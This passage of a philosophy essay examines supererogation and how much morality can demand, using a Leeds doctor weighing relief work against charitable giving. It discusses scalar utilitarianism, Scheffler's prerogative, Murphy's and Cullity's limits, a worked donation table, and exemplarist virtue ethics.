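Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, avoids the paradox by removing the line between required and optional acts. On his scalar view, acts are better or worse than one another, and morality at its most basic contains no further fact about which of them are required. For the doctor, relief work is better than giving a tenth, which is better than doing nothing, and Norcross does not need to say which of these is her duty.

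The scalar view weakens the simplicity argument for anti-supererogationism. Fritts and Miller object to setting the threshold for duty below the best act, but they still set one at the best act, while Norcross sets none. His view also fits the fact that small differences in giving rarely seem to matter as much as the difference between right and wrong. It is hard to believe that a doctor who gives 10 percent of her income has done her duty while a colleague who gives 9.9 percent has done wrong.

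The main objection to the scalar view is that people need the idea of wrongness for other purposes. On this view, it is much worse for Stan to beat up Jerry for a car than to leave him alone, but there is no further fundamental fact that he must not do it. Defenders can reply that societies have good practical reasons to condemn and punish such acts, which may be true, but most people think the beating deserves condemnation because it is wrong, not because calling it wrong helps discourage it.

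Spencer Case argues that the scalar view is no less demanding than the utilitarianism that always requires the best act. On the scalar view, the doctor who stays in Leeds has not failed in a duty, but she cannot defend her choice by saying that she has done all that morality requires. If moral reasons matter to her, she still has as much moral reason to go as she would if going were a duty.

### The all-or-nothing problem

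Any view that makes great sacrifices optional faces a puzzle that Joe Horton published in 2017. *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* gives a version in which a building is collapsing on two people. A passer-by can walk away, or she can hold open an escape route and lose both her arms. If she holds it open, she can save one person or both, and saving both would not injure her any further. Three judgements seem right. She may save nobody. Saving only one would be wrong, since she would be letting the other die for no reason. And she does not have more reason to save nobody than to save one.

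These judgements conflict with the natural assumption that there is always more reason to do something permissible than something wrong. It implies that she has more reason to walk away than to save one person, so if she were unwilling to save both, it would apparently be better for her to save nobody.

The doctor's choice can take the same form. Suppose she could also spend the year at a second relief post, where she would give up just as much but treat fewer patients. The moral reason for going there is 20 and her sacrifice is 60, so the reason overall is −40. The first post has both a stronger moral reason (40 against 20) and a stronger reason overall (−20 against −40), so Portmore's rule makes the second post wrong. The rule would therefore forbid her to spend a year treating the wounded there, yet permit her to stay in Leeds and give a tenth, for which the moral reason is only 10.

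Horton's own solution is that if the passer-by is willing to lose her arms, she must save both people. This avoids recommending that she walk away, but it means that being willing to make a sacrifice can create a duty to make it. Exemplars would then have stricter duties than other people because they are more generous. Portmore, who had revised his theory by 2019, instead denies that there is more moral reason to save one person than to save nobody, which is hard to believe when that person's life is at stake.

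*Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* accepts all three judgements and rejects the assumption that wrong acts always have less reason in their favour than permissible ones. It gives walking away a reason of 1 and a prerogative of 10, because walking away spares the passer-by's arms. Saving one person has a reason of 5, saving both has a reason of 10, and neither rescue has a prerogative. Walking away is permissible because its reason and prerogative add up to 11, more than the 10 in favour of saving both. Saving only one person is wrong because it has 5 against that 10, but it is still better than walking away because it has a reason of 5 rather than 1. This is the most attractive solution because it explains what is wrong with saving only one person without implying that saving nobody would be better.

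Horton used the problem to argue that people who give to charity must sometimes choose the charity that does the most good, even if they had no duty to give. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, rejects the assumption he finds behind such arguments, that everyone must do the most good by default and personal sacrifice is grounds for an exception. Someone who never accepted that default needs another reason to think that a donor must choose the most effective charity. The collapsing building example provides one, but only for cases in which a person lets somebody die when they could have saved him without any further sacrifice. Few aid workers choose between two posts that are equally dangerous, far from home and suited to their skills, so the puzzle gives little reason to criticise their choices.

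### Whether sacrifice is what makes an act optional

Under Portmore's rule, whether the doctor has a duty to go depends on what she would lose by going. Dorsey defends a related claim, that at least some supererogatory acts would have been required if they had not involved a significant sacrifice. He also suspects that most or all supererogatory acts involve such a sacrifice. Archer argues in *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* that sacrifice cannot be the general reason such acts are not duties, because some people gain by helping.

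Archer's example is the Free Help Guy, an anonymous Londoner who offered help to strangers online. He found one man's estranged father, helped several people get jobs, and said he had got more out of it than anyone. Archer contrasts him with an imaginary man, No Help Nigel, who finds helping people even more boring than daytime television. If helping is optional only when it requires a sacrifice, the Free Help Guy has a duty to spend his free afternoons helping people, while Nigel may watch television.

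The same thing happens in the doctor's case. Imagine a second doctor who loves relief work and would feel guilty at home, so that going would be a sacrifice of only 20. Her overall reason to go is now 20, compared with 7 for giving a tenth, so Portmore's rule requires her to go, while her less compassionate colleague may stay. Archer finds it unfair that a weaker conscience should release someone from a duty. Susan Wolf distinguishes a loving saint, whose happiness lies in other people's happiness, from a rational saint, who does as much good through willpower and gets no pleasure from it. Oddly, if duty depends on sacrifice, the loving saint has more duties than the rational one and may never be able to go beyond them.

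Archer accepts that the same act can be a greater sacrifice for one person than for another. A football fan who has promised to help a friend move house may be excused if her team is playing in a cup final that day, although someone who dislikes football would not be. Defenders of the sacrifice view, such as Dorsey, could give a partial answer by counting pleasures like football but not the satisfactions and pains of conscience. That would remove most of the unfairness between the two doctors, since guilt about staying home would no longer reduce the sacrifice of going. It would work less well for the Free Help Guy, who seems simply to enjoy what he does.

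Archer proposes instead that people need room to choose and pursue their own projects. He draws on Violetta Igneski, who argues that the duty to help others includes giving them the chance to lead meaningful lives, so it cannot deny the same chance to the person who helps. On this account, the Free Help Guy was free to collect stamps instead, and the doctor who would love relief work may stay in Leeds and write a novel. It also explains why the soldier must save his comrades when he can do so safely, since a single easy rescue leaves his plans intact.

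Sacrifice still matters. The soldier who covers the grenade loses every project he has, but it would be strange to explain his freedom to refuse by mentioning his plans and not his death. Archer's cases show that an act can be optional without being a sacrifice, which is compatible with Dorsey's more cautious claim that some acts are optional only because they are sacrifices. If a doctor dreads leaving home, the sacrifice and her need for room to choose her own life both support her freedom to stay, but only the second does if she would be happier abroad.

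## How much sacrifice morality can require

If the prospect of a large loss can release someone from a duty, we need to know how large the loss must be. Some moral theories seem to require impossibly large sacrifices before they release anyone, a complaint known as the demandingness objection. It is usually raised against consequentialism, the family of theories (utilitarianism is the best known) on which the right act is always the one with the best results for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* illustrates the problem with an evening spent watching television. By consequentialist standards, watching is wrong if you could do more good at a food bank, and working at the food bank is wrong if you could do still more good delivering medical aid in Africa.

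Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes the breadth of a demanding moral theory, which applies to every moment of a person's life, from its depth, meaning how much of her own welfare she must give up. He also points out that rejecting consequentialism doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to let a stranger die when she could easily save him has to explain why she may ever stop helping, since there are always more strangers to save.

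*Care and demandingness*, a blog essay, observes that people don't reject claims about facts or their own interests for being too demanding, which raises the question of why they should reject moral claims on that ground. A patient who hears that her treatment will be exhausting can't conclude that she is well. Moral duty may be different if, as Darwall thinks, it consists of what people can reasonably demand of one another, because the size of a sacrifice affects whether it is reasonable to demand it. But someone who sees morality mainly as caring about what happens to others has less reason to expect that it will never require too much.

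### Cost, lost options and difficulty

Most philosophers measure a moral theory's demands by how much well-being a person loses in meeting them. Sobel (2007) mentions other measures in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. A person may care about a project out of proportion to what it adds to her well-being, and a theory might be demanding because it leaves her few options, even if those options are pleasant. Suppose the doctor in Leeds would be equally happy as a surgeon or a malaria researcher, and research would do slightly more good. A theory that requires her to choose research makes her no worse off, but it leaves her no choice in a very large decision.

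McElwee (2023), in *Cost and Psychological Difficulty*, argues that how hard an act is matters separately from how much the person loses by doing it. He thinks this helps explain why people may favour themselves and their families over strangers, and even their short-term good over their long-term good. Giving up cigarettes, for example, leaves a smoker better off overall but is still demanding. Richard Yetter Chappell's version of consequentialism limits how much willpower morality can require in a situation, and requires people to do as much good as they can with the effort they are making.

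If difficulty limits duty, a miser who finds it agonising to part with £50 owes less than a colleague who gives easily. This resembles the unfairness Archer saw in letting a weak conscience release someone from a duty. I think difficulty is a better reason to blame the miser less for not giving than to say she owes less.

### Whose losses count

Sobel thinks the objection that consequentialism demands too much fails however we measure demands. He imagines Joe, who has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one, and Sally, who will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney, which the objector thinks is too much to ask. But Sally could make the same complaint about a morality that lets Joe refuse, since she would lose her life and he would lose only a kidney. If only the size of the loss mattered, her complaint would be stronger.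 The objector must already believe that the losses morality requires people to accept count for more than the losses it allows them to suffer. Consequentialists deny this, so the objector is assuming what needs to be proved.

Common-sense morality can also be very demanding. Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even if she will die without it, and hardly anyone thinks this rule is too demanding. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, adds that common-sense morality might be extremely demanding in circumstances unlike ours. If so, it is partly luck that it requires only modest sacrifices from most people.

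The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty applies to a particular person, so how demanding it is depends only on its effects on that person. If Joe had a duty to give Sally the kidney she needs, he would lose a kidney because of that duty, but if he refuses and she dies, she doesn't lose her life because of any duty of her own. Woollard (2016), in *Dimensions of Demandingness*, agrees that people who object that morality demands too much treat some losses differently from others, and argues that each difference can be explained, though not all in the same way.

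The encyclopedia's reply is right about what "demanding" means, but it doesn't show that Joe's loss should decide the matter when Sally's is greater. That requires a further claim, perhaps that his body is his own and she has no right to it. Similarly, when the doctor in Leeds says that going abroad would be too great a sacrifice, her defence is incomplete, because the patients she might have treated stand to lose more. She also needs to explain why she is entitled to decide how to use her own life.

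### Williams on the projects that make a life one's own

Bernard Williams objected in 1973 that consequentialism requires people to treat even the projects and commitments that make them who they are as no more important than anyone else's, and to drop them whenever that would do more good. His example is George, a chemist who strongly objects to chemical and biological weapons. Someone urges George to take a job developing them, because otherwise it will go to a more enthusiastic chemist who will make faster progress. Williams thought it absurd to require George to set his convictions aside because taking the job would have better consequences.

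The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that George's case is only partly about sacrifice. George thinks taking the job would be wrong, not just that he may refuse it. A theory can also be too demanding without threatening anyone's identity, for instance by forbidding people ever to relax. Sobel adds that Williams's complaint is persuasive only while we imagine projects that leave other people unhelped. It has no appeal when a project requires hurting people. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) similarly argues that morality need not accommodate the life of a sadist who earns his living by torturing political prisoners, however coherent that life may be.

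Williams's argument works best for large commitments. If the doctor has spent fifteen years building a children's cancer unit in Leeds, she would lose much more than comfort by leaving it. But his argument does little to justify spending her money on a new kitchen.

### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler proposed a more general protection, which he called an agent-centred prerogative. It permits each person to count her own interests *M* times as heavily as anyone else's. She may do what she prefers unless some better act is open to her and

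*total net loss to others if she does what she prefers > M × net loss to her if she does the better act.*

Suppose *M* is 10. A year of relief work would lower the doctor's well-being by 60 units and raise other people's by 400. Since 400 is less than 10 × 60, or 600, she may stay at home. A gift that saves a life might lower her well-being by 2 units and raise someone else's by 100. Since 100 is more than 10 × 2, or 20, she must give. Under the prerogative she may always do what is best, so going abroad would be good but not required.

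Scheffler calls this mathematical precision wholly artificial, and he leaves open how large *M* should be and whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require. If *M* were 2, the doctor would have to go abroad, but if it were 100, she wouldn't even have to make the gift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation in which the multiplier grows with the loss. A person might have to put up with a headache to bring someone else a benefit five times as great as her loss, but she wouldn't have to lose her legs unless the benefit was twenty or thirty times as great as that loss.

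In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan (1984) asks why morality should let people give extra weight to their own interests. Scheffler answers that people naturally care more about their own projects than an impartial observer would, and that morality should reflect this. Kagan doubts that this follows, because people also do many things that morality ought to condemn. If a natural tendency were enough to justify a permission, it would soon justify complete selfishness.

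Kagan reviewed several attempts to limit the duty to do good and thought none had succeeded. Heyd, like Urmson, treated duty as the minimum people need to live together. Kagan replied that people surely must save a stranger's life when they can do so without sacrifice, even though society would survive perfectly well if nobody did. Thomas Nagel argued that a person's wish to become a first-rate pianist gives her a reason to practise but gives others little or no reason to care whether she does. Kagan objected that if such personal reasons outweigh the good of others, it is hard to see why she may still sacrifice her own aims to help them. He concluded that the fault may lie in the common belief that consequentialism requires too much, rather than in consequentialism itself.

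Later philosophers have offered other justifications for the permission to refuse some sacrifices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that our bodies, time and money would not really be ours if we had to give them up whenever someone else could benefit slightly more. Kagan could reply that this only restates the permission. But he assumes that the permission needs a deeper justification while the duty to promote the good does not, which is disputable. If we may start from the belief that other people's suffering matters, we may also give some weight to the belief that Urmson's soldier isn't obliged to die.

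Kagan's other objection is more damaging. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. A multiplier large enough to permit them to keep the money would also seem to permit a man to kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the formula compares losses regardless of who caused them. Scheffler replies that giving up the inheritance is a smaller sacrifice, since losing money one already has usually hurts more than failing to gain it, and killing for it brings horror, shame and the risk of prison. That is true for most nephews, but it does not explain why a callous nephew who is certain to escape detection must not kill his uncle either. As with Stan and the car, the prerogative must not permit people to violate the rights of others.

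### Murphy's fair share

Liam Murphy (2000) argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* that the complaint about excessive demands is misconceived and amounts to little more than a defence of the status quo. He thinks the real fault of utilitarianism is that it is unfair to the people who obey it, because when others do nothing, it requires those who are already helping to do the others' share too. Murphy therefore defends a limit like the £5 one that Singer rejected, under which nobody has to give more than she would if everyone were doing their part.

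Murphy's limit lowers what the doctor owes for global poverty, which millions of people could help to relieve, but not what she owes when nobody else can help. If two people are drowning, nobody else is near and she can save them only by giving up her life, the limit does not excuse her.

The limit can also permit too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which two people could save a third for $20, and one of them refuses to pay his $10. On Murphy's view, the other has no duty to pay the full $20, so the third person may die for want of $10. The one who refused has certainly treated the other contributor unfairly, but the third person hasn't, and it seems wrong that he should die because of it.

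In a review of Cullity's 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, published under the same title, Brand-Ballard sets out a further argument of Cullity's. When most affluent people don't do their share, those who do face a new joint task of helping everyone the others have abandoned. They must divide this task fairly, and because there are so few of them for so many people in need, each fair share is enormous. Murphy would deny that they must take on the new task, but his reason has to be fairness to them, and it is hard to see why that should outweigh a life when the extra cost is $10.

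### Counting sacrifices one by one or together

None of this deals with repeated sacrifice, which made the difference in Timmerman's case of Lisa and her hundreds of ponds. Cullity shows why a multiplier doesn't help much. If the doctor must give £4,000 whenever the benefit to someone else is more than ten times her loss, she must give it again for the next person. After twenty such gifts she may have lost a great deal, but the people she helped have still gained more than ten times as much in total.

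Cullity calls this the iterative approach, because it treats each new person in need as if they were the first. Brand-Ballard quotes its conclusion, the "Extreme Demand", which requires the doctor to keep contributing until there are no more lives to save, or until her share of the cost of saving one more would itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse her. The alternative is an aggregative approach, which takes account of everything she has already given. Cullity thinks it faces the same difficulty that Lisa's case raised, that past generosity does nothing for the next child.

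He nevertheless rejects the Extreme Demand, on the following grounds:

1. It can be wrong to refuse someone easy help with ordinary good things, such as being reunited with a dear friend or finishing a lifelong project.
2. If it would be wrong for a person to have something, her interest in having it cannot oblige anyone to help her get it. A gangster whose gun has jammed has no claim on a passing mechanic.
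3. If the Extreme Demand is true, it is wrong for people with money to spare to pursue friendships and projects beyond what they need to keep going as donors.
4. So nobody would be obliged to help them with these things, which contradicts the first step.

Brand-Ballard admires the argument but isn't persuaded by it. The gangster's aim is wrong in itself, while friendship is wrong, if the Demand is true, only because it uses up money and time that could have saved someone. He compares this to the case of a woman who drops a bag of diamonds, most of them stolen, in a river. Her interest in the ones she owns is still a reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to. He adds that refusing to save a drowning man who has been less generous than he should have been makes nobody more generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection. If the doctor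 gives away $1,000 and a poor family spends some of it on pleasures, those pleasures still benefit the family, and by more than the money would have benefited her, even if the family ought to have passed it on.

These objections show that someone can accept the Extreme Demand and still help other people with their friendships without contradicting herself. But she must believe that nearly all of those people act wrongly whenever they spend money on dinner with an old friend. That is hard to accept, though a determined defender of Singer may do so.

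In Brand-Ballard's rough summary, Cullity's own limit on sacrifice lets people pursue any good important enough that others would be morally required to help them keep it. This protects friendship, family, serious projects and community life, but not every purchase. *Requirement* (2004), the chapter in which Cullity draws practical conclusions, describes the result as "not puritanical" but still demanding.

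A simpler solution would be to cap the total sacrifice a person must make in her life. But someone who had reached the cap would then be allowed to refuse to spend $1 to save a drowning child, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A better approach, according to the encyclopedia, is to let the required ratio of benefit to sacrifice rise as a person gives more, so that she can eventually stop making substantial gifts but must still make trivial ones. The ratio might also fall for someone who has spent years ignoring chances to help. People who say at retirement that they want to "give back" may partly have this in mind.

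### What one doctor would have to give

These limits are easier to compare in pounds. Suppose the doctor in Leeds is a newly appointed National Health Service consultant, single and without children or debts. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- She earns £110,000 a year, roughly the starting salary for a consultant in England, and takes home about £66,000 after tax, National Insurance and pension contributions.
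- A gift of £4,000 saves one life. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has put the figure for its top charities at roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so this is near the upper end. The cost stays the same however much she gives.
- She gives only from her pay and not from savings, and receives no tax relief on her gifts.
- Under Singer's stronger principle, she needs £16,000 a year to house and feed herself and go on working as a doctor. If she kept less, she would soon have nothing to give.
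- Under Murphy's limit, ending severe poverty would cost £500 billion a year. A billion better-off people, who take home £25,000 each on average, share the bill in proportion to their income. Each owes 2 percent of take-home pay.
- Under a limit like Cullity's, £46,000 pays for a decent home, time with friends and family, and the projects she cares most about. She gives the rest.
- The ten percent pledge applies to her salary before tax.

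The costs of ending poverty and of a life that satisfies Cullity are illustrative; neither Murphy nor Cullity supplied them.

| Standard | Annual gift | Share of take-home pay | Left to live on | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's stronger principle | £50,000 | 76% | £16,000 | 12.5 |
| Cullity-style limit | £20,000 | 30% | £46,000 | 5 |
| Ten percent pledge | £11,000 | 17% | £55,000 | 2.75 |
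| Murphy's fair share | £1,320 | 2% | £64,680 | 0.33 |

Over a thirty-year career at the same salary, the doctor would save about 375 lives under Singer's principle and 10 under Murphy's. If saving a life cost £8,000, these numbers would halve, but the gifts in the table would stay the same.

Murphy's figure is the least secure. If ending severe poverty cost five times as much, the doctor's share would rise to £6,600. It could rise much further if the shared task were to do as much good as possible, because everyone would then have to keep giving until giving more would harm them as much as it helped others. Cullity's figure depends on how generously we interpret "important". A doctor whose serious project is restoring a yacht might claim to need much more than £46,000. Setting the pledge at a simple tenth avoids such disputes, but no argument from Singer, Murphy or Cullity shows that duty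 stops there.

Only Singer's principle requires a financial sacrifice close to an exemplar's. Most of a consultant's colleagues would consider her a saint in Urmson's sense if she lived on £16,000 so that strangers could survive. The Cullity-style limit would noticeably change how she lives, but she would keep her friends, home and main interests. Under the pledge she would give far more than Murphy asks and still live comfortably, and under Murphy's limit she would barely notice the difference.

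The doctor who gives away £50,000 is still safe in Leeds, however, while her former colleague at MSF may be in danger. Singer's principle applies to time and personal risk as well as money, so it might require the Leeds doctor to go abroad too. It might equally require her to stay, if her donations would save more people than her work abroad.

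## Theories that define right action by what exemplars do

On the theories considered so far, what the doctor in Leeds owes depends on how much she would lose compared with what other people would gain. Other theories define right action and duty by reference to admirable people. If one of these theories is true, her former colleague at MSF might set a standard of duty by definition, however large a sacrifice meeting it would require.

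### Pointing to good people

*Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (Zagzebski, 2013) outlines a theory of this kind, now known as exemplarism, which starts from an idea in the philosophy of language. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that "gold" means, roughly, whatever is the same element as *that*, said while pointing at a sample. On their account, people could talk about gold for thousands of years without knowing its atomic structure, even if they had false beliefs about it, and chemists could later find out what it is. Zagzebski thinks "good person" works the same way. Good people are people like *that*, where "that" picks out someone such as Francis of Assisi, so nobody has to define goodness first.

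In Zagzebski's theory, if we admire people we come across in life or in stories, and still admire them after reflection, we trust the feeling and treat them as exemplars. Biographers and psychologists can then investigate what makes them good, as chemists investigated what makes something water. Zagzebski accepts that exemplars may turn out to have nothing in common, in which case "good person" would be more like "tasty drink" than like "water". She thinks it more likely that there are several different ways to be good.

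She also holds that admiring people brings an urge to imitate them, though not always by doing what they did. For example, she admires Robert Falcon Scott, who died in 1912 on his expedition to the South Pole. She has no wish to go there herself, but she would like to be the kind of person who could do such a thing.

Birondo (2017), reviewing Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, describes her three types of exemplar. The hero stands out for courage, the saint for charity and the sage for wisdom. Her example of a hero is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief who hid Jews in the sewers of a Nazi-occupied Polish city. He began doing it for money and hoped it would redeem his sins, but Zagzebski still counts him as an exemplar of courage. Her sage is Confucius. Croce notes in *Moral Exemplars in Education* that her saint is Jean Vanier, who devoted his life to people with severe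 mental disabilities.

Once we have exemplars, we can use them to define other moral terms. Vaccarezza, in *The exemplary and the right*, quotes eight definitions from Zagzebski's 2017 book, of which these matter most here:

- A virtue is a trait we admire in an exemplar.
- A desirable life is one that an exemplar desires.
- A right act for a particular person is what an exemplar, or more exactly a practically wise person, would think the balance of reasons favours for that person in her circumstances.
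- A duty is an act that an exemplar demands of herself and of others. She would feel guilty if she failed to do it, and she would blame others who failed.

These definitions are meant to identify right acts and duties, not to explain what makes an act right or a duty. Birondo reports Zagzebski's view that people would still have duties if there were no exemplars. We can therefore learn what duty is from what an exemplar demands, as we can learn what gold is from a sample of it.

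### The practically wise person

Zagzebski had a model in Aristotle, who held that each virtue lies between two extremes, at the point where a person of practical wisdom would place it. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and rashness. A soldier cannot use a formula to work out where cowardice ends, so he needs good judgement, which the practically wise person has.

Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. "Characteristically" means acting in character, so a lie told in a panic isn't right just because an honest person told it. Hursthouse makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, in which even a virtuous person's choice may be too terrible to call right.

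Hursthouse's virtuous person is hypothetical, while Zagzebski's exemplars include real people. Followers of Aristotle such as Hursthouse usually begin by asking what human flourishing is and then which traits it involves. Zagzebski begins with people we admire, before deciding which of their traits are virtues or whether their lives go well. According to Vaccarezza, Hursthouse's virtuous person guides us to what is already right, whereas Zagzebski's whole theory rests on its exemplars.

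Under Hursthouse's rule, the doctor in Leeds should ask what a generous and courageous person would do in her position, with her skills, patients and family. Such a person might well stay in Leeds. But if the model of a virtuous person is Albert Schweitzer, who left Europe to run a hospital in Gabon, the rule may require far more of her.

### Kant's objection

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a theory of morality cannot begin with examples, because we must first judge by moral principles whether someone is fit to be one. Even Jesus, he wrote, must match our idea of moral perfection before we can recognise him as perfect. Kant allowed that examples encourage people by showing that it is possible to do what duty commands.

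Vanier's case makes this objection hard to dismiss. In 2020, the year after he died, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche, the network of communities he had founded, found that he had sexually abused at least six women. Zagzebski's theory can allow for such discoveries. She argues that we could be wrong about some exemplars, as we could about some samples of water, but not about most of them.

But the comparison doesn't explain how we discover the mistake. A chemist rejects fool's gold because its structure differs from that of other samples. Vanier's admirers stopped regarding him as a saint because they knew that sexual abuse is wrong. They didn't need to compare his psychology with Confucius's. A defender of exemplarism could reply that they had learned this from other people they admired, and children probably do learn from people before they learn principles. But how someone acquired a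 belief doesn't settle whether it is justified. Kant seems right that moral judgement must be able to correct admiration, even if that judgement need not be a principle worked out in advance.

Different groups also admire different people. Birondo worries that Zagzebski's theory could settle such disagreements by "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll". Zagzebski answers that only admiration that survives careful reflection counts, but careful people may still disagree. Someone who doubts that doctors have a duty to work in war zones can also doubt that a volunteer who demands it of them is a good judge of duty, so pointing to the volunteer will not settle the argument.

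### What a flawed person should do

Another objection applies even if everyone agrees on who is virtuous. The philosopher Robert Johnson published it in 2003, and *Virtues for the Imperfect* (Nieswandt and Hlobil 2018) sets it out in detail. A habitual liar wants to become more honest, so he starts writing down every lie he tells, hoping this will help him stop.

Suppose the liar has just told his sister that he posted a cheque, when he hasn't. Under Hursthouse's rule, he should do what a virtuous person would do in his circumstances. If those circumstances include being a habitual liar, no virtuous person could be in them, so nothing follows from the rule about what he should do. If they include only the sister and the cheque, a virtuous person would have told the truth and would have no lie to write down. The rule doesn't make keeping the list right on either reading. Yet the liar has good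 reason to keep it, and most people would think better of him for doing so.

Following the rule can also lead someone to act wrongly. Nieswandt and Hlobil mention Gary Watson's example of a bad-tempered squash player who has just lost. A virtuous loser would walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but this player shouldn't, because he couldn't control his anger. The problem affects nearly everyone, since full virtue is rare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* points out.

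Philosophers have proposed several replies:

- Daniel Russell and Liezl van Zyl distinguish what a person ought to do from what is right in the full sense. The liar ought to keep his list, but keeping it isn't a fully right act. Nieswandt and Hlobil object that a theory should still explain why the list is a good idea and deserves some praise.
- Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, defines right action by a virtuous person's reasons instead of her acts. The liar and an honest person can both act out of respect for others, although only one of them needs a list. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, replies with the television drama *Dexter*, about a serial killer who murders criminals who have escaped punishment. He and his step-sister, a police detective, both want justice and a safer city. If sharing those reasons makes an act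 right, Dexter's murders are right.
- McAleer suggests, among other solutions, that an act is wrong if a fully vicious person would characteristically do it. A fully vicious person wouldn't try to improve, so the liar must. Nieswandt and Hlobil answer that nobody could be fully vicious, because a person can't be both cowardly and rash about the same thing.
- Nieswandt and Hlobil themselves argue that a virtuous person has dispositions she never needs to use. One of them might be a disposition to keep a list of lies if she ever became a liar. This is ingenious, but someone whose honesty had collapsed might have lost that disposition too.

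Zagzebski's 2017 definition of a right act offers a simpler solution. The right act for the liar is what a practically wise person would think the liar has most reason to do, even if she wouldn't do it herself. She can recommend the list without ever having needed one, and she can tell the squash player to go straight to the changing room.

The definition works because it treats the exemplar as an adviser. An experienced MSF surgeon might think that a colleague who panics under pressure, or who has a sick child at home, should stay in Leeds. On this version of exemplarism, the surgeon's judgement about her colleague could help to show the colleague's duty, but her own decision to go could not. This version therefore depends heavily on how far exemplars' judgements about duty deserve trust.

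Zagzebski also argues that people improve in stages, so a beginner does better to imitate someone only a little better. This is sensible advice, but it implies that the best people's conduct doesn't show everyone else what to do now.

### Whether saints inflate duty

In the summer of 2009 a car hit a tree, overturned and caught fire with a mother and her two children inside. John and Joel Rechlitz, off-duty firefighters from Milwaukee, climbed in to get them out and were badly burned. One of them later said there had been no question about what they were going to do. Nobody blamed the bystanders who stayed out of the car.

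Grigoletto (2018) uses the rescue to distinguish two ways of following an exemplar. An admirer can draw a general lesson, such as to be ready to make sacrifices for others, or try to do exactly what the exemplar did. He thinks exact copying is impractical, because the brothers were trained and most people aren't. It also makes duty look far too demanding. Heroes often call what they did their duty, and if everyone else accepts that standard, very few people will ever do their duty. Vaccarezza similarly complains that exemplarism "normalises" supererogatory acts by turning them into duties.

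The charge is fair against Hursthouse's rule if saints are the only virtuous people, but less clearly fair against Zagzebski. By her definition, something is a duty only if exemplars would also blame others for not doing it. If a firefighter felt he had no choice but thought no worse of the bystanders, his reaction does not show that they had a duty to join him. Her definition of a right act does not create the duty either, because an exemplar could think the balance of reasons favours going into the car and still not blame those who stay outside.

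Zagzebski's definition risks inflating duty when exemplars do blame others. Mohandas Gandhi made severe demands on his family and followers and reproached them when they fell short. It is hard to believe that they had a duty to do everything he would have blamed them for not doing. Other exemplars would have been more forgiving, and the definition provides no way to decide whose judgment to accept.

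Grigoletto treats the general lesson as the ordinary standard and exact copying as supererogatory. This helps only if the lesson is modest, but his admirer concludes that she "ought to be ready to sacrifice [herself] in order to be altruistic", which could still require a great deal. His other suggestion, that we can admire particular acts and traits without taking the whole person as a model, is more useful. For example, he admires his grandmother's devotion to her family although she cheats at cards.

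### Choosing a different exemplar

An obvious way to keep duty from expanding to include saintly acts is to choose a less saintly model. Kawall (2009), in *Virtue Theory, Ideal Observers, and the Supererogatory*, considers a rule on which an act is right if and only if a satisfactorily virtuous person, good but not saintly, would characteristically do it. Under this rule, Schweitzer could go beyond duty because his conduct would no longer define it.

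Kawall rejects the rule, partly because it is unclear how virtuous a "satisfactorily" virtuous person must be. The rule also gives absurd results. If "right" means "required", and decent people characteristically act foolishly when very drunk, then everyone who is very drunk has a duty to act foolishly. If "right" means "permissible", saintly acts become impermissible, since satisfactorily virtuous people don't do them. The rule might also permit terrible things that decent people do. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, many ordinary volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks.

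Kawall's own proposal uses imaginary judges who are virtuous, fully informed and unimpaired by things like drink or coercion. An act is a duty if all of them would consider it required, and supererogatory to the extent that they would consider it supererogatory. Suppose seventy of a hundred such judges would say that going abroad was beyond the Leeds doctor's duty, and thirty would say that she had to go. Going would then be largely supererogatory, and she would have no duty to go.

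On Kawall's account, an idealised Gandhi, however strict, could not create a duty for everyone unless the other judges agreed with him. Gandhi's followers could still be ashamed of falling short of standards they had freely adopted and were able to meet. A real exemplar therefore sets only a standard of aspiration, although idealised exemplars jointly set the standard of duty.

The judges still need some basis for their verdicts. Kawall suggests that they could consider the risks an act involves, the sacrifices a person has already made, and difficulties such as phobias. Scheffler, Cullity and others tried to weigh much the same considerations without any judges. Kawall insists that the judges' weighing ultimately settles what is supererogatory. But any good reasons the judges have for excusing the doctor seem to excuse her by themselves, and without such reasons it is hard to see why the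 judges' agreement should matter.

Vaccarezza keeps a person as the standard of duty, but chooses Aristotle's practically wise person over the saint. This person has all the virtues, though at an ordinary level. The change avoids some of Kawall's absurd results, since a wise person would have refused to give the shocks. People should learn to notice what matters and weigh reasons as the wise person would, and then apply that skill to their own lives rather than copy what the wise person does. The doctor might learn from a wise older colleague how to balance her patients' needs against her children's, and reach a different decision from his.

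Vaccarezza defines a supererogatory act as one that a saint would feel obliged to do in an extreme situation but that an ordinarily virtuous person need not do. Her example of a saint is a doctor who gives up a comfortable life to work in a poor country, and who is also honest and kind to the people around her. Oskar Schindler, who saved hundreds of Jews but habitually deceived people and was unfaithful to his wife, shows what courage and altruism can achieve in an emergency, but not how to live in general.

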